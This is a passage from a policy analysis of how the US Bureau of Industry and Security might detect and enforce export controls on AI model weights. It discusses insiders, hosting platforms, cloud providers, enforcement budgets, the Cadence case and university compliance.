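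**Insiders** can explain why someone sent a file, which a log does not show. Many people at Cadence knew something was wrong, including technicians who had visited what one of them called a "military based campus". BIS takes tips online and by telephone, and Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025) reported Senate support for a whistleblower programme. But in a six-person laboratory, perhaps only one other person knows about the transfer, and that person may be a student whose degree depends on the group's leader.

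**Hosting platforms** such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model and which accounts can open a private copy. They could also help find leaked weights by searching automatically for exact copies, which have the same digital fingerprint as the original file. Further training would change the fingerprint, and investigators would then have to compare the weights directly. A public upload often isn't a violation, since developers can lawfully publish most models.

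Cloud providers know who rents their computers, how much computing each customer uses and how much data moves in and out. This information could reveal that a listed institute was renting American machines under another name. It would rarely reveal which model the institute was running, since providers do not normally inspect customers' files. A transfer of 14 gigabytes is too ordinary to attract attention, and a small biological model can run on a laboratory's own computer.

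BIS can send an officer abroad to check that an exported machine is where the buyer said it would be. An officer could also confirm that a laboratory has a set of model weights on a secure computer, but could not confirm that nobody has made another copy.

### BIS's agents and budget

BIS has few people to follow up such leads. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked for the following increases:

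| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement funding | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The budget would also add 38 engineers and technical experts to the part of BIS that handles licensing, partly to support enforcement cases. Kessler did not mention biologists. He reported that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the corporate settlements he cited all concerned chips, electronics or related software.

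Congress may not provide all the money. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), a spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, went to the full House in May, and Kessler was still making his case in July. The previous year, the administration wanted $303 million for the whole agency, including money for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A Senate committee approved $211 million, $20 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts the final amount at $235 million, so BIS got roughly two-fifths of the increase it sought.

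Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That may be true of cases like Cadence. But if BIS judges its agents by the fines they bring in, the agents will have little reason to spend months on a university group that gave away a file.

The Entity List also needs constant updating. BIS warned Cadence about CSCC in an is-informed letter in November 2021 and added CSCC to the list in June 2022, more than seven years after listing NUDT. Trade policy can delay listings further. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the administration had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China during trade talks. If BIS pauses new listings, exporters who check the list won't find newly created front companies on it, and BIS has to warn exporters one at a time.

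### Companies and laboratories

The threat of penalties probably deters companies better than it deters academic laboratories, but it did not deter Cadence well for five years. Until 2019 the company had only one export control officer, who trained several of the salespeople on the CSCC account. Some of those salespeople concealed the customer's identity. One salesperson received almost half of their 2020 pay in commissions that may have come from CSCC.

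The 2020 compliance review finally stopped the sales. Companies are easier to deter than laboratories, mainly because they can set up a department to look for problems and have sales and export rights to lose if it fails. A biotechnology start-up with ten employees may have no such department, so in this respect it is closer to a laboratory than to Cadence.

Universities have compliance offices, but these have less control over what scientists do. For a 2020 audit, the Government Accountability Office visited nine universities and found gaps in how some of them assessed risks, trained staff and checked their own compliance. It recommended that the Commerce and State Departments improve their guidance for universities. Most academic work falls under the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, so a scientist may go years without handling a file that needs a licence and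 then fail to recognise such a file.

The motive is usually different too, since a scientist who shares weights with a colleague earns no commission and may think of it as ordinary cooperation. If the transfer was a mistake, the university will probably pay any fine, and a larger fine would do little to prevent the next mistake. It would help more if the research group kept restricted weights on a server that records downloads, marked the files clearly and had someone to ask before sending them abroad. Funding agencies could require these steps as a condition of their grants. None of this would stop a scientist determined to help a weapons programme. The possibility of prison might, but only if the scientist thought there was a fair chance of getting caught.

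BIS has been fairly lenient with universities that report their own violations. In 2021 Princeton University paid $54,000 to settle 37 alleged violations after telling BIS that it had sent animal pathogens abroad without licences. For model weights, BIS could go further and promise not to fine a laboratory for a first accidental transfer if the laboratory reported it within, say, 30 days and handed over its logs. BIS would forgo some small fines but learn of transfers it has almost no chance of discovering on its own.
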